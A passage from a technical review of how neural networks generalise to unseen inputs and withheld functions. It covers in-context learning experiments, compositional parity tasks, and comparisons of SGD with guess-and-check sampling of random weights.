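A network can recover the hidden bits as z1 = x1, z2 = x1x2 and z3 = x1x2x3, with a total complexity of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If it has to learn only z3, computing z3 directly has a complexity of 3, so recovering the other hidden bits brings no benefit. Zhang and colleagues prove that for a single task, the direct solution is never more complex than one that recovers the hidden bits.

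Many tasks can use the same representation, which can reduce the total degree of what must be learned. Suppose each of n tasks is to compute a different weighted sum of the hidden bits that includes z3. Solving the tasks directly has a total degree of 3n. Recovering the hidden bits first has a total degree of 6 + n, which is lower once there are at least four tasks. The general theorem shows that, with d hidden bits, the shared representation gives a lower total whenever it reduces the tasks' combined degree by more than d².

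Learning the right representation also requires a suitable mix of tasks. If the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, every representation that preserves the information does equally well on average in the long run. But if tasks of low degree in the hidden bits get even slightly more weight, the best representation recovers exactly those bits, apart from their order and signs.

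The benefit appears when a new task has a gap in its training data. In the example, let the new target be x1x2x3, and let no training input have more than one hidden bit equal to −1. This leaves four inputs:

| z1, z2, z3 | x1, x2, x3 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | +1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1, −1, −1 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1, +1, −1 | −1 |

A network that works with the observed bits and is biased towards low degree learns x1 − x2 + x3, which fits all four examples but has an average squared error of 4 over all eight inputs. A network with the same bias that has recovered the hidden bits learns z3, the only degree-1 function of those bits that fits the examples, and makes no errors. The second network succeeds because the target is simple when written in the hidden bits.

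Zhang and colleagues prove a general version for training inputs with at most r hidden bits equal to −1. Their printed theorem describes the target as a parity of many hidden bits, but the argument makes sense if the target has high degree in the observed bits and degree at most r in the hidden bits. This reading also fits their discussion of the result. If the target's degree in the hidden bits is also higher than r, the preference for low degree again leads to the wrong function.

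Two assumptions limit how far this applies to real networks. The first is that networks minimise the total degree of their internal steps. Experiments on Generalization on the Unseen do not show this, because they measure the degree of the whole function a network has learned. The second, which the theorem about recovering the hidden bits requires, is that every combination of those bits can occur while the network learns its representation. The network may therefore have already processed the "unseen" inputs in earlier tasks, and lack only their labels for the new task.

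## Tests that withhold whole functions

In the earlier tests, each network learned one function from data with a gap. A tester can instead train a single network on many functions from a family, then test it on a function withheld from training. The network has to work out the new function from a few examples given with the question.

### Learning a function from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, gave this test its usual form. Their main family was the linear functions of 20 numbers, each defined by 20 coefficients. Training repeats four steps:

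1. Draw a random function from the family.
2. Draw random inputs and compute their labels.
3. Write the inputs and labels in one sequence, called the prompt, and have a transformer predict each label from the pairs before it.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to reduce the squared error, then start again with a new function.

The researchers ran 500,000 rounds with 64 prompts each, so the network trained on 32 million functions. In the test they drew a new function and gave the network some labelled examples and one unlabelled input, the query. They did not change the network's weights, so its only information about the new function came from the prompt. The ability to learn a function from examples in the prompt, with the weights fixed, is called in-context learning.

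The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, has no error with 20 or more examples.

The network must have computed new coefficients from the prompt, because reusing the most similar function from its training would have given much larger errors. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of 32 million random functions would have an error of about 0.2, over 300 times the network's. They also trained a network on only 10,000 functions, the best of which would have an error of about 0.5. This network did almost as well as the original, so it must have computed new coefficients too.

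A second shortcut is to copy labels from similar inputs in the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers fixed the sign of each of the 20 numbers across all the examples but not in the query, so the query was unlike any of them. The error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004. But when they made all inputs three times as large, it rose to 0.58. Rescaling the inputs does not affect least squares, so the network had learned a procedure that resembles least squares on inputs of the usual size, not least squares itself.

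### Two choices, and two kinds of simplicity

In such a test, training selects a procedure for turning prompts into answers, and that procedure then selects a function for each prompt. A preference for simple functions could enter at either stage, and the test score does not show which.

The training data can create a preference at the second stage. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on linear functions with only three non-zero coefficients out of 20. After ten examples its error was 0.09, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a method designed for such functions. Ordinary least squares, which chooses the fit with the smallest coefficients, would have an error of about 0.5. This transformer favours functions that depend on few inputs, but only because all its training functions did. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) found in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection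 Capabilities in Transformer Models* that a transformer trained only on functions with two non-zero coefficients did badly on functions with 20, and that one trained only on functions with 20 did badly on functions with two.

To learn about SGD's own bias, a tester has to check which procedure a network learns in the first stage when several would do well in training.

### Functions from a new family

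A network trained on linear functions can be tested on a new linear function or on a function from a different family. The second test is harder, because the network may have learned a procedure that is correct only for linear functions.

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on random two-layer ReLU networks and tested it on linear functions. After 50 examples, its error was 0.05, close to the 0.04 of a ReLU network trained on the same examples with Adam. The training family does include linear functions, since two ReLU units can compute one exactly, but a random draw practically never produces one.

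Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared more families of functions in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* They trained separate transformers on linear functions, weighted sums of squared inputs and ReLU networks, and tested each on the other two families. With enough examples in the prompt, each transformer's error approached that of a model from its own training family fitted to those examples by gradient descent. A transformer trained on linear functions thus answered a quadratic prompt with roughly the best linear fit.

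The shape of the error curve supports this reading. When a linear model has exactly as many examples as coefficients, it can fit every label, including the part that no linear function explains, but this often requires very inaccurate coefficients. Its error therefore peaks at that point and falls again with more examples. The transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions had the same peak at 20 examples when tested on a new family. They were applying a procedure that worked generally only for functions in the family they were trained on.

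Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of two families of functions. The transformers needed hardly any extra examples to work out which family a prompt came from, but they did much worse on functions between the families. One trained on straight lines and cosine waves handled either kind well, but its predictions were erratic when the prompt came from the sum of a line and a wave and both parts were large. It also failed on waves whose frequencies were extremely rare in training, at most about 100 in a billion.

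A line plus a wave has a short description, so a learner with a broad preference for short descriptions should have handled it. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that success may depend more on which functions the training data cover than on the network's inductive bias. Wang and colleagues found that a transformer trained on a mixture of linear functions, quadratic functions and ReLU networks behaved less erratically. On four new families, including cubic functions, it did about as well as the best of three transformers that were each trained on only one family from the mixture. The best of the three was always the one trained on ReLU networks, which can approximate many other functions, so that family's flexibility may explain why the failures were milder.

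### Boolean families

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, ran the test on functions of bits. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on the last input of a prompt for the transformer, for copying from the nearest examples in the prompt, and for an ordinary ReLU network trained from scratch on the prompt's examples.

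| Family | Input bits | Inputs in prompt | Nearest examples | ReLU network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of some bits or their opposites | 28 | 70 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| OR of three such ANDs | 28 | 100 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Majority of some bits | 28 | 100 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Parity of two bits | 10 | 140 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
| Parity of any set of bits | 20 | 140 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

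There are over 22 trillion ANDs of this kind, and a typical training run covered about 1.3 million, so the test functions almost certainly did not appear in training. Training on another family, threshold functions, also transferred to ANDs. These functions compare a sum of selected bits with a small fixed number. After training on them, the transformer scored over 90 percent on ANDs, better than on new threshold functions.

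The transformer's failure to learn the parity of two bits is strange. With ten bits there are only 45 such functions, and each wrong one disagrees with the labels half the time. After ten examples, an average of 0.04 wrong functions would remain, so a network that stored all 45 and eliminated those that contradicted the examples would have scored nearly 100 percent. Copying from the nearest examples would have scored 82 percent. The transformer trained on parities learned neither method, although a transformer in a separate test learned to copy from the nearest examples perfectly.

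Bhattamishra and colleagues drew the test functions from the same 45 used in training, so this was a failure to learn the task at all, not a failure on withheld functions. They found that transformers did better on families whose members resemble one another. Two random ANDs agree on most inputs, because both are usually false, whereas two different parities agree on exactly half and so are uncorrelated. The earlier theorem about noisy gradient descent relies on this lack of correlation.

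### Building new functions from known steps

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, did withhold parities, and made them learnable by changing the labels. Each example in the prompt contains the running parity after each relevant bit, not only the final answer. If the relevant bits are 2, 5 and 7, the label is the sequence x2, x2x5, x2x5x7. Each step has degree at most 2 because it multiplies the previous result by one more bit, although the whole function has degree 3.

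A function is now a series of T steps, with D choices at each step. This gives D^T possible functions, but a learner may need to see each *choice* only once. If the training functions are a random sample of size n, the probability that a particular choice never occurs at a particular step is below e^(−n/D). There are D × T such cases, so with

n = D × ln(100 × D × T)

the probability that any choice is missing is at most 1 percent. For 15 bits and seven steps this is about 139 functions out of 171 million possible series. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that some learner then succeeds on a new function with probability of at least 98 percent, given unlimited data on each training function and enough examples in the prompt. The proof constructs a learner that first identifies the steps and then matches them to the prompt. It does not show that a transformer trained by SGD will do this.

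Their experiments suggest that it can. With 15 bits, a transformer trained on about 122 parities scored above 95 percent on the rest, whether the parities had three relevant bits or seven. With seven relevant bits, more than 6,300 parities were withheld from training. Without the intermediate results, the transformer scored only slightly above chance on withheld parities with two relevant bits out of ten, however many others from that family it had trained on.

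Parity makes it easy to check whether the network just picked a function from training. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so every trained function would score 50 percent on a withheld one. The network scored higher, so it must have combined steps in new ways. A linear classifier trained on the network's internal activations also identified the position of the next relevant bit between 91 and 100 percent of the time, which suggests that the network identifies each step from the prompt and then carries it out.

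The network may still be choosing each step from a list. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this by withholding functions according to a rule instead of at random, using parities of three bits out of ten. The counts below assume the relevant positions are always in increasing order, as in the paper's examples.

| Withheld parities | Number withheld, out of 120 | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| Those that use both bit 4 and bit 6 | 8 | 96.2% |
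| Those with bit 5 as the second relevant bit | 20 | 45.6% |

In the first case, the network had used bits 4 and 6 in the right places, but never together. In the second, it had used bit 5 only in the first or third step. A person who understood the task would apply the same operation at every step and find these cases no different. The network failed completely, as it would if it had a separate list of choices for each step. The networks in the frozen-bit experiments also failed to transfer a rule from one window to another.

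The result also means that the high average scores depend on how the training functions were sampled. If each function's seven relevant bits, out of 15, are listed in increasing order, only one of the 6,435 possible functions starts with bit 9. A random sample of 122 functions will usually miss it, and failing on such rare functions would barely lower the average.

Abedsoltan and colleagues found similar scaling for chains of additions and multiplications, where a few hundred training functions were enough for a family of over 33 million. For chains of word translations between languages, the number of training functions needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, faster than the theory predicts, possibly because errors accumulate. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, make a related theoretical argument about language models. A model that picks among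 its training tasks cannot pick one that was absent from training, but it can perform that task as a chain of familiar ones, with an error that adds up over the steps. They assume that someone supplies the chain, as the intermediate labels do in the parity experiments.

### How widely the training functions are spread

Linear functions allow a more exact study of sampling, because each function's coefficients can be treated as a direction in space. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions of ten numbers whose directions lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction (180° includes every direction). They then tested the networks on functions at all angles, with 50 examples per prompt.

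When the training range ended at about 120° or less, the networks did well only on directions inside it. When the range extended further, they did about equally well on all directions, including on functions that pointed almost exactly the opposite way from the centre of the range. For a range ending at 120°, using the nearest trained function in place of those opposite functions would give an error of 0.85 to 1, about as bad as always answering zero. The networks trained on wider ranges had therefore learned a general procedure.

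The threshold does not seem to depend on the proportion of directions covered in training. It was about the same in three dimensions, where a range of 120° includes 75 percent of all directions, as in ten, where it includes 94 percent. Training on the negative of every withheld function is not enough either, since a range of 90° already includes them. Adding noise to the labels moved the threshold to about 135°, while changing the number of layers had no effect.

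With few examples in the prompt, the networks trained on narrow ranges beat least squares on functions inside their range, because training had already narrowed down the possibilities. Specialising therefore lowers the training loss here, whereas in Generalization on the Unseen all the competing functions fit the training data equally well.

Goddard and colleagues varied the number of training functions from 4 to 2,048 and found that networks trained on only a few functions could fit those but not new ones, even when the training functions were widely spread. They also cite work by Hill and colleagues (2025), in which transformers failed on functions whose coefficient vectors were at right angles to all those in training. If no training function depends on some direction of the input, a network can ignore that direction without making any training errors, as it can with a frozen bit.

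### The general procedure as an early stage

When the number of training functions is limited, there is a precise way to distinguish selection from a general procedure. Raventós and colleagues (2023) compared a transformer's answers with those of two ideal methods. The first averages the predictions of all the training functions, giving each one the weight

e^(−(its squared errors on the prompt, added up) / 2ε²)

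where ε² is the variance of the noise in the labels. No method does better in training. The second is ridge regression, a form of least squares for noisy labels, which is best for new functions and ignores the list. With few training functions the transformers behaved like the first method, and with many they behaved like the second, even though it is slightly worse in training.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain this with degree, here meaning the degree of a polynomial in the numbers that make up the prompt. If the inputs are random with variance 1, a simple estimate of the coefficients is the average of each example's input multiplied by its label. The prediction for the query is then

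average over the examples of label × (input · query)

Each term multiplies three numbers from the prompt, so the formula has degree 3. It works for any linear function. Choosing among the training functions requires additional terms of degree 5 and above, which depend on finer details of how those functions are distributed.

Turnbull and Simon calculated the order in which models with fixed features learn these terms, and checked it with a random features network trained by SGD. The network first learned the average of its training functions. After 100,000 to a million prompts it had learned the degree-3 term, and it did well on new functions because it had not yet finished fitting its training data. After about ten million prompts it began to learn the higher terms, and its error on new functions rose again.

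The theory predicts that the number of training functions matters less than how they are distributed. Turnbull and Simon trained a network on only four functions of three numbers, with coefficients spread evenly in all directions. It generalised almost perfectly to new functions and had not begun to memorise after a billion prompts. They also trained 12-layer transformers with Adam on sets of 256 functions that had the same average and spread but differed in finer statistics. The transformers trained on ordinary random functions generalised and then memorised. Reducing the fourth-order statistics, which describe how often extreme coefficients occur, delayed memorisation, and removing them prevented it throughout training.

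This is the best evidence from withheld functions that training favours low degree, since the researchers predicted the effect and then produced it by changing the data. But the degree-3 term is a crude method. With 20 coefficients and 40 examples, its error is at best about 0.34, while the transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.0006. That transformer must have learned many terms of higher degree, which it needed for accuracy rather than for memorising. The evidence also concerns what a network learns first, rather than whether it chooses the simpler of two perfect fits. In these experiments the general procedure fits the training data less well than the memorising one, so a network that learns the general procedure has stopped short of the best fit.

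## Does the preference come from SGD or from the architecture?

Researchers trained almost every network in these tests by gradient descent or a variant of it, so the results cannot show how much of the preference for simple functions is due to the training method. Perhaps most of the weight settings that fit the training data compute simple functions. In that case, almost any method of fitting the data would usually produce a simple function, and SGD would contribute little to the preference.

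### Guess and check

One way to separate the two explanations is to find networks without gradient descent. The researcher draws all of a network's weights at random and keeps the network only if it labels every training example correctly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) call this guess and check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Any preference for some functions over others can then come only from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. If SGD finds the same functions about equally often, it adds little to that preference.

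The check does not alter the relative odds of two interpolators. If a random network computes the function f with probability P(f), then f's share of the networks that pass is

P(f) / (the sum of P over all interpolators)

An interpolator that is a thousand times as common as another before the check is still a thousand times as common afterwards.

Guess and check is extremely slow. Choosing between two labels by coin flip fits 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion. Direct comparisons with SGD therefore use tiny training sets, and comparisons on larger sets require approximations or theorems.

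Gradient descent and random sampling give different results in the earlier model w1x1 + w2x2, whose two weights have to add up to 2. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), which gives 0 on the new input (1, −1). Random sampling draws the weights from independent normal distributions with mean 0 and equal variance, and keeps only the pairs that add up to 2, or very nearly. The output on (1, −1) is w1 − w2, which is independent of w1 + w2, so it is as random among the kept pairs as it was before the selection.

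### Random weights favour simple functions

The case for the architecture starts with Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), who found that ReLU networks with random weights compute simple Boolean functions far more often than complex ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, give the relation as

P(f) ≤ about 2^(−aK + b)

where K is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the function's outputs and a and b are constants.

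A preference for simple functions has to be very strong to matter, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If P(f), the probability that a random network computes the function f, falls like 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If P(f) falls more slowly, a random network will most likely compute a complex function.

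Mingard and colleagues tested this on functions of seven bits, of which there are about 3 × 10^38. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation. With tanh, the preference for simple functions weakens as the random weights get larger, so the researchers could vary its strength by changing the scale of the weights. They drew 100 million sets of weights. At the smaller scale, the random networks were spread fairly evenly over the levels of complexity. At a scale eight times larger, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most networks computed complex ones.

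The researchers then used a variant of SGD to train networks with small and large starting weights on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with small starting weights did much better on simple targets. They typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the networks with large starting weights learned functions more complex than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

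Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the learned functions without modelling the training. For each level of complexity they multiplied two numbers: how often random networks have that complexity, and

(1 − error)^m

which is the chance that a function with a given error fits m random training examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs fits 64 random examples about 0.1 percent of the time. The predictions captured the main trends for three targets and several sizes of training set.

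This is good evidence that the complexity of the learned function depends heavily on the network's random initial weights. It does not rule out a role for SGD, because changing the scale of the weights also changes where SGD starts. Mingard and colleagues accept that SGD may add useful preferences, particularly by letting the hidden layers adapt to the data. They also tested the networks on the remaining inputs from the small set used to draw the training data, rather than on a region excluded from training by a rule.

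### Counting individual functions

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the probabilities of individual functions. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same two-class data, usually stopping each one as soon as it fitted every training example. They recorded the labels each network gave to a fixed set of test examples, and counted two networks as the same function if their labels were identical. The tasks included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews.

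Guess and check would have taken far too long here, so the researchers estimated its results with Gaussian processes. The outputs of an extremely wide network with random weights follow a joint normal distribution, so known formulas give the effect of fixing the outputs on the training examples. Whether the result is exact or approximate depends on the loss.

The estimated probabilities of different functions that fit the training data exactly varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions made few errors on the test examples. SGD, Adam and three other optimisers mostly found the most probable functions, at rates close to the estimates. The researchers conclude that SGD is not the main source of the preference, although batch size and the choice of optimiser make small differences.

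Two features of the method may make the agreement look closer than it is. The estimates assume infinitely wide layers, and very wide networks often undergo lazy training, in which SGD hardly changes the hidden layers. The comparisons based on squared error also included only functions that both methods had found. The test examples came from the same data sets as the training examples, so the agreement may not extend to an unseen domain.

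### Sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check directly on LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two classes of digits or photographs using 2 to 32 training images. Such a network can fit all the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks found by guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD.

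This result depends on comparing only networks with similar losses, computed after rescaling each network's weights. Otherwise, according to the researchers' slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would have done "much much better", because guess and check mostly finds networks with higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When each starting weight was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3 percent.

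Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the last training image is classified correctly. The gradients then almost vanish and SGD effectively stops. Guess and check does not have this problem, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by the same positive number does not change which class gets the higher output.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random interpolators, which already fitted every training image. In almost all cases, further training improved their accuracy on new images. SGD therefore has a bias towards some interpolators that their share of the weight space does not explain. The architecture matters too, since random interpolators beat guessing by about 33 percentage points on this task, and SGD added another 13.5.

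Peleg and Hein then varied the size of LeNets, MLPs and small residual networks, using up to 32 training images of digits or 24 photographs. Greater width improved SGD-trained networks but left random interpolators about the same. Greater depth made random interpolators worse and SGD-trained networks worse or no better. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm of depth to the architecture. They do not expect depth to be harmful in general, because deep networks often do well with more data. All the test images came from the same two classes as the training images.

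### Why random interpolators can generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that random interpolators generalise well if some small network, the teacher, computes the correct labels. Let p be the probability that a large random network computes the teacher's function. On average, guess and check draws such a network within 1/p attempts, so it is in effect choosing from about 1/p functions drawn without looking at the data. A function with an error above ε fits n random examples with a probability below e^(−εn). The chance that any of the bad functions passes the check is therefore at most about

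e^(−εn) / p

which is small once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

The other half of the proof shows that p is not too small. A large network computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the output weights of all the others are zero. The input weights of the unused units can have any value, so a huge number of settings compute the same simple function. Suppose every weight takes one of Q values, including zero. A network with d inputs, one hidden layer of H units and no added constants then matches a teacher with h units with a probability of at least

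1 / Q^(dh + H)

For a large network with 15 inputs and 100 hidden units, a teacher with four units, and 256 possible values per weight, the exponent is 160, although the large network has 1,600 weights. About 9,000 examples are then enough for an error below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. A standard bound that counts all 1,600 weights would require about 89,000 examples, more than the 32,768 possible inputs.

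The theorem measures error on the training distribution, and it counts a network as equivalent to the teacher if the two agree there. This matters in the two-bit case, where (−1, −1) never occurs in training. The product x1x2 and the smaller of x1 and x2 then count as the same function. A ReLU network of this kind needs four hidden units to get the sign of the product right on all four inputs, but only three for the smaller of the two bits:

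max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, −x1) − max(0, −x2)

This function is positive at (1, 1) and negative everywhere else, so it has the wrong sign at (−1, −1) when the target is x1x2. If functions that need fewer units take up more of the weight space, guess and check will favour this one. It can then fail on the unseen domain even though the guarantee for ordinary test inputs holds.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Copying the teacher exactly has zero probability in that case, so they show that the copy still works after small changes to every weight. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a large network of width W and depth D, the error is at most about

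w × d × W × D / n

apart from constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, compared with about nine million weights in the large network. Their theorem also allows some wrong labels, which the network has to fit along with the rest. If a share c of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly W × c, so for a network of width 100 it is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a hundred is wrong. Here too the error is an average over the training distribution.

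Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved that the error can reach exactly zero. Each training example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, which typically removes one dimension from the set of fitting weights. Eventually only weights that compute the teacher's function remain, apart from a set of zero probability. The number of examples needed is at most

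(number of weights) − (dimension of the set of weights that compute the teacher's function) + 1

The theorem requires error-free labels, a teacher that the network can represent, continuous inputs, and an activation function that is analytic (locally equal to a power series), such as tanh.

Under these conditions the network is right on every possible input, even in regions with no training examples, because the values of an analytic function in one small region determine it everywhere in a connected space. This reasoning does not apply to bits, which are isolated points, or to an input that never varies in training. It also requires an exact fit, and a network with a tiny training error can still be badly wrong far from the data.

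### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a task that resembles a test on an unseen domain. The target is a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one. All its rows are multiples of a single row, so nine numbers determine it. Each training example gives a weighted sum of the 25 entries. The model is a product of several matrices, with an activation between them in some versions.

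Fifteen training examples leave ten independent combinations of the entries undetermined. The researchers scored the model only on those combinations, so a good score had to come from a preference for the right kind of matrix.

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check fails when the model is very wide and its activation is linear or antisymmetric, like tanh. As the width grows, the entries of the random product become independent normal numbers, so, as in the two-weight model, fixing the measured combinations gives no information about the others. Random networks that fit the data then do no better than random networks that ignore it. But an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from very small starting weights recovers a low-rank matrix in a two-layer linear model, given suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues believe they are the first to prove that gradient descent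 can generalise better than guess and check.

Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the target has rank one, nearly all the deep linear models that fit the data are close to the target. The proof applies when the overall size of the product is fixed, and the probability of failure falls in proportion to 1/depth. Experiments with two layers of varying width, and with up to ten layers of width five, agreed with both theorems.

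The table compares these results with those for images.

| Change | Images, guess and check | Images, SGD | Matrices, guess and check | Matrices, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider | About the same | Better | Worse, down to chance | Good throughout |
| Deeper | Worse | Worse or about the same | Better | Good throughout |

Both studies found that width does not help guess and check, but their results for depth differ, perhaps because of the targets. Depth pushes random linear models towards rank one, and in these experiments the correct solution had rank one. For a deep image classifier, there is no guarantee that the effect of depth suits the task in this way. The theorem about width fixes the tolerance for training error while the width grows, so it does not rule out that guess and check would generalise well with a stricter tolerance at each width.

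### Random transformers and flat minima

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied which functions transformers with random weights compute on very long inputs. They proved that, with probability 1, such a function has many inputs for which the output hardly depends on any single bit. Weights that compute a function with no such inputs have zero volume in parameter space.

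The theorem excludes parity, where flipping any bit always changes the output. It also excludes the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. That function has degree 1 and an average sensitivity of 1, so this preference differs from a preference for low degree. The theorem does not exclude majority, since flipping one bit of a long input rarely changes which value is in the majority, and the researchers found that transformers learn majority reliably.

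Transformers do learn functions of one or two bits on fifteen-bit inputs. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires a single set of weights to give clear answers at every input length. By that standard, a transformer whose normalisation layers contain the usual small positive constant can compute only constant functions.

SGD can converge towards a function even when the set of weights that compute it has zero volume. In the two-weight model, gradient descent converges to the line w1 + w2 = 2, which has no area. But training only gets close to such a set, and almost all weights near it still fail on long enough inputs. The theorem is about random weights rather than test performance, and it is more relevant to length generalisation than to tests that hold out a region of fixed-length inputs.

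The error bound by Lintilhac and Shaikh combines the two explanations. It relies on flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Experiments suggest that SGD tends to find these, especially with small batches. Lintilhac and Shaikh replace SGD with an idealised learner that minimises

training loss + α × (size of the weights) + β × sharpness

where sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the solution, and α and β set the strength of each preference. They construct a transformer by hand for targets with k terms of degree D, and show that its sharpness grows no faster than k × D³. The learner supplies the preference for flatness, and the architecture determines which functions have flat solutions.

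For a target made of ten two-bit products on 20 bits, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples if the researchers measure one of its terms numerically. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, roughly 1,900 times the number of possible inputs. The bound requires weights that are both smaller and flatter than those of the constructed transformer. Minimising the sum does not guarantee this, but in experiments trained transformers were better on both measures by a factor of about 100. Since the bound covers only the training distribution, it cannot show whether flatness would favour the target or the minimum-degree interpolator on an unseen domain.

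### The missing comparison

Agreement between SGD and guess-and-check on ordinary test inputs doesn't show that they agree on an unseen domain. The two methods could find interpolators that differ only on that domain, and ordinary test inputs would not reveal the difference.

None of these studies directly compared SGD with guess and check on small Boolean tasks, where the comparison would take little compute. With four input bits and one frozen during training, there are only eight training inputs, and labels assigned by coin flips match all eight once in 256 attempts on average. Researchers could use guess and check to measure how often random networks that fit the training data ignore the frozen bit, then train networks of the same design with SGD to see whether that rate changes.

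The indirect evidence from unseen domains points to both architecture and gradient descent. In the experiments of Abbe and colleagues, the MLP-Mixer leaked more than the MLP and the transformer under the same training method, and the MLP's leakage changed with the learning rate. In their theorems, the preference comes from the fixed first layer in the random features model, and from gradient descent with small starting weights in deep linear networks.
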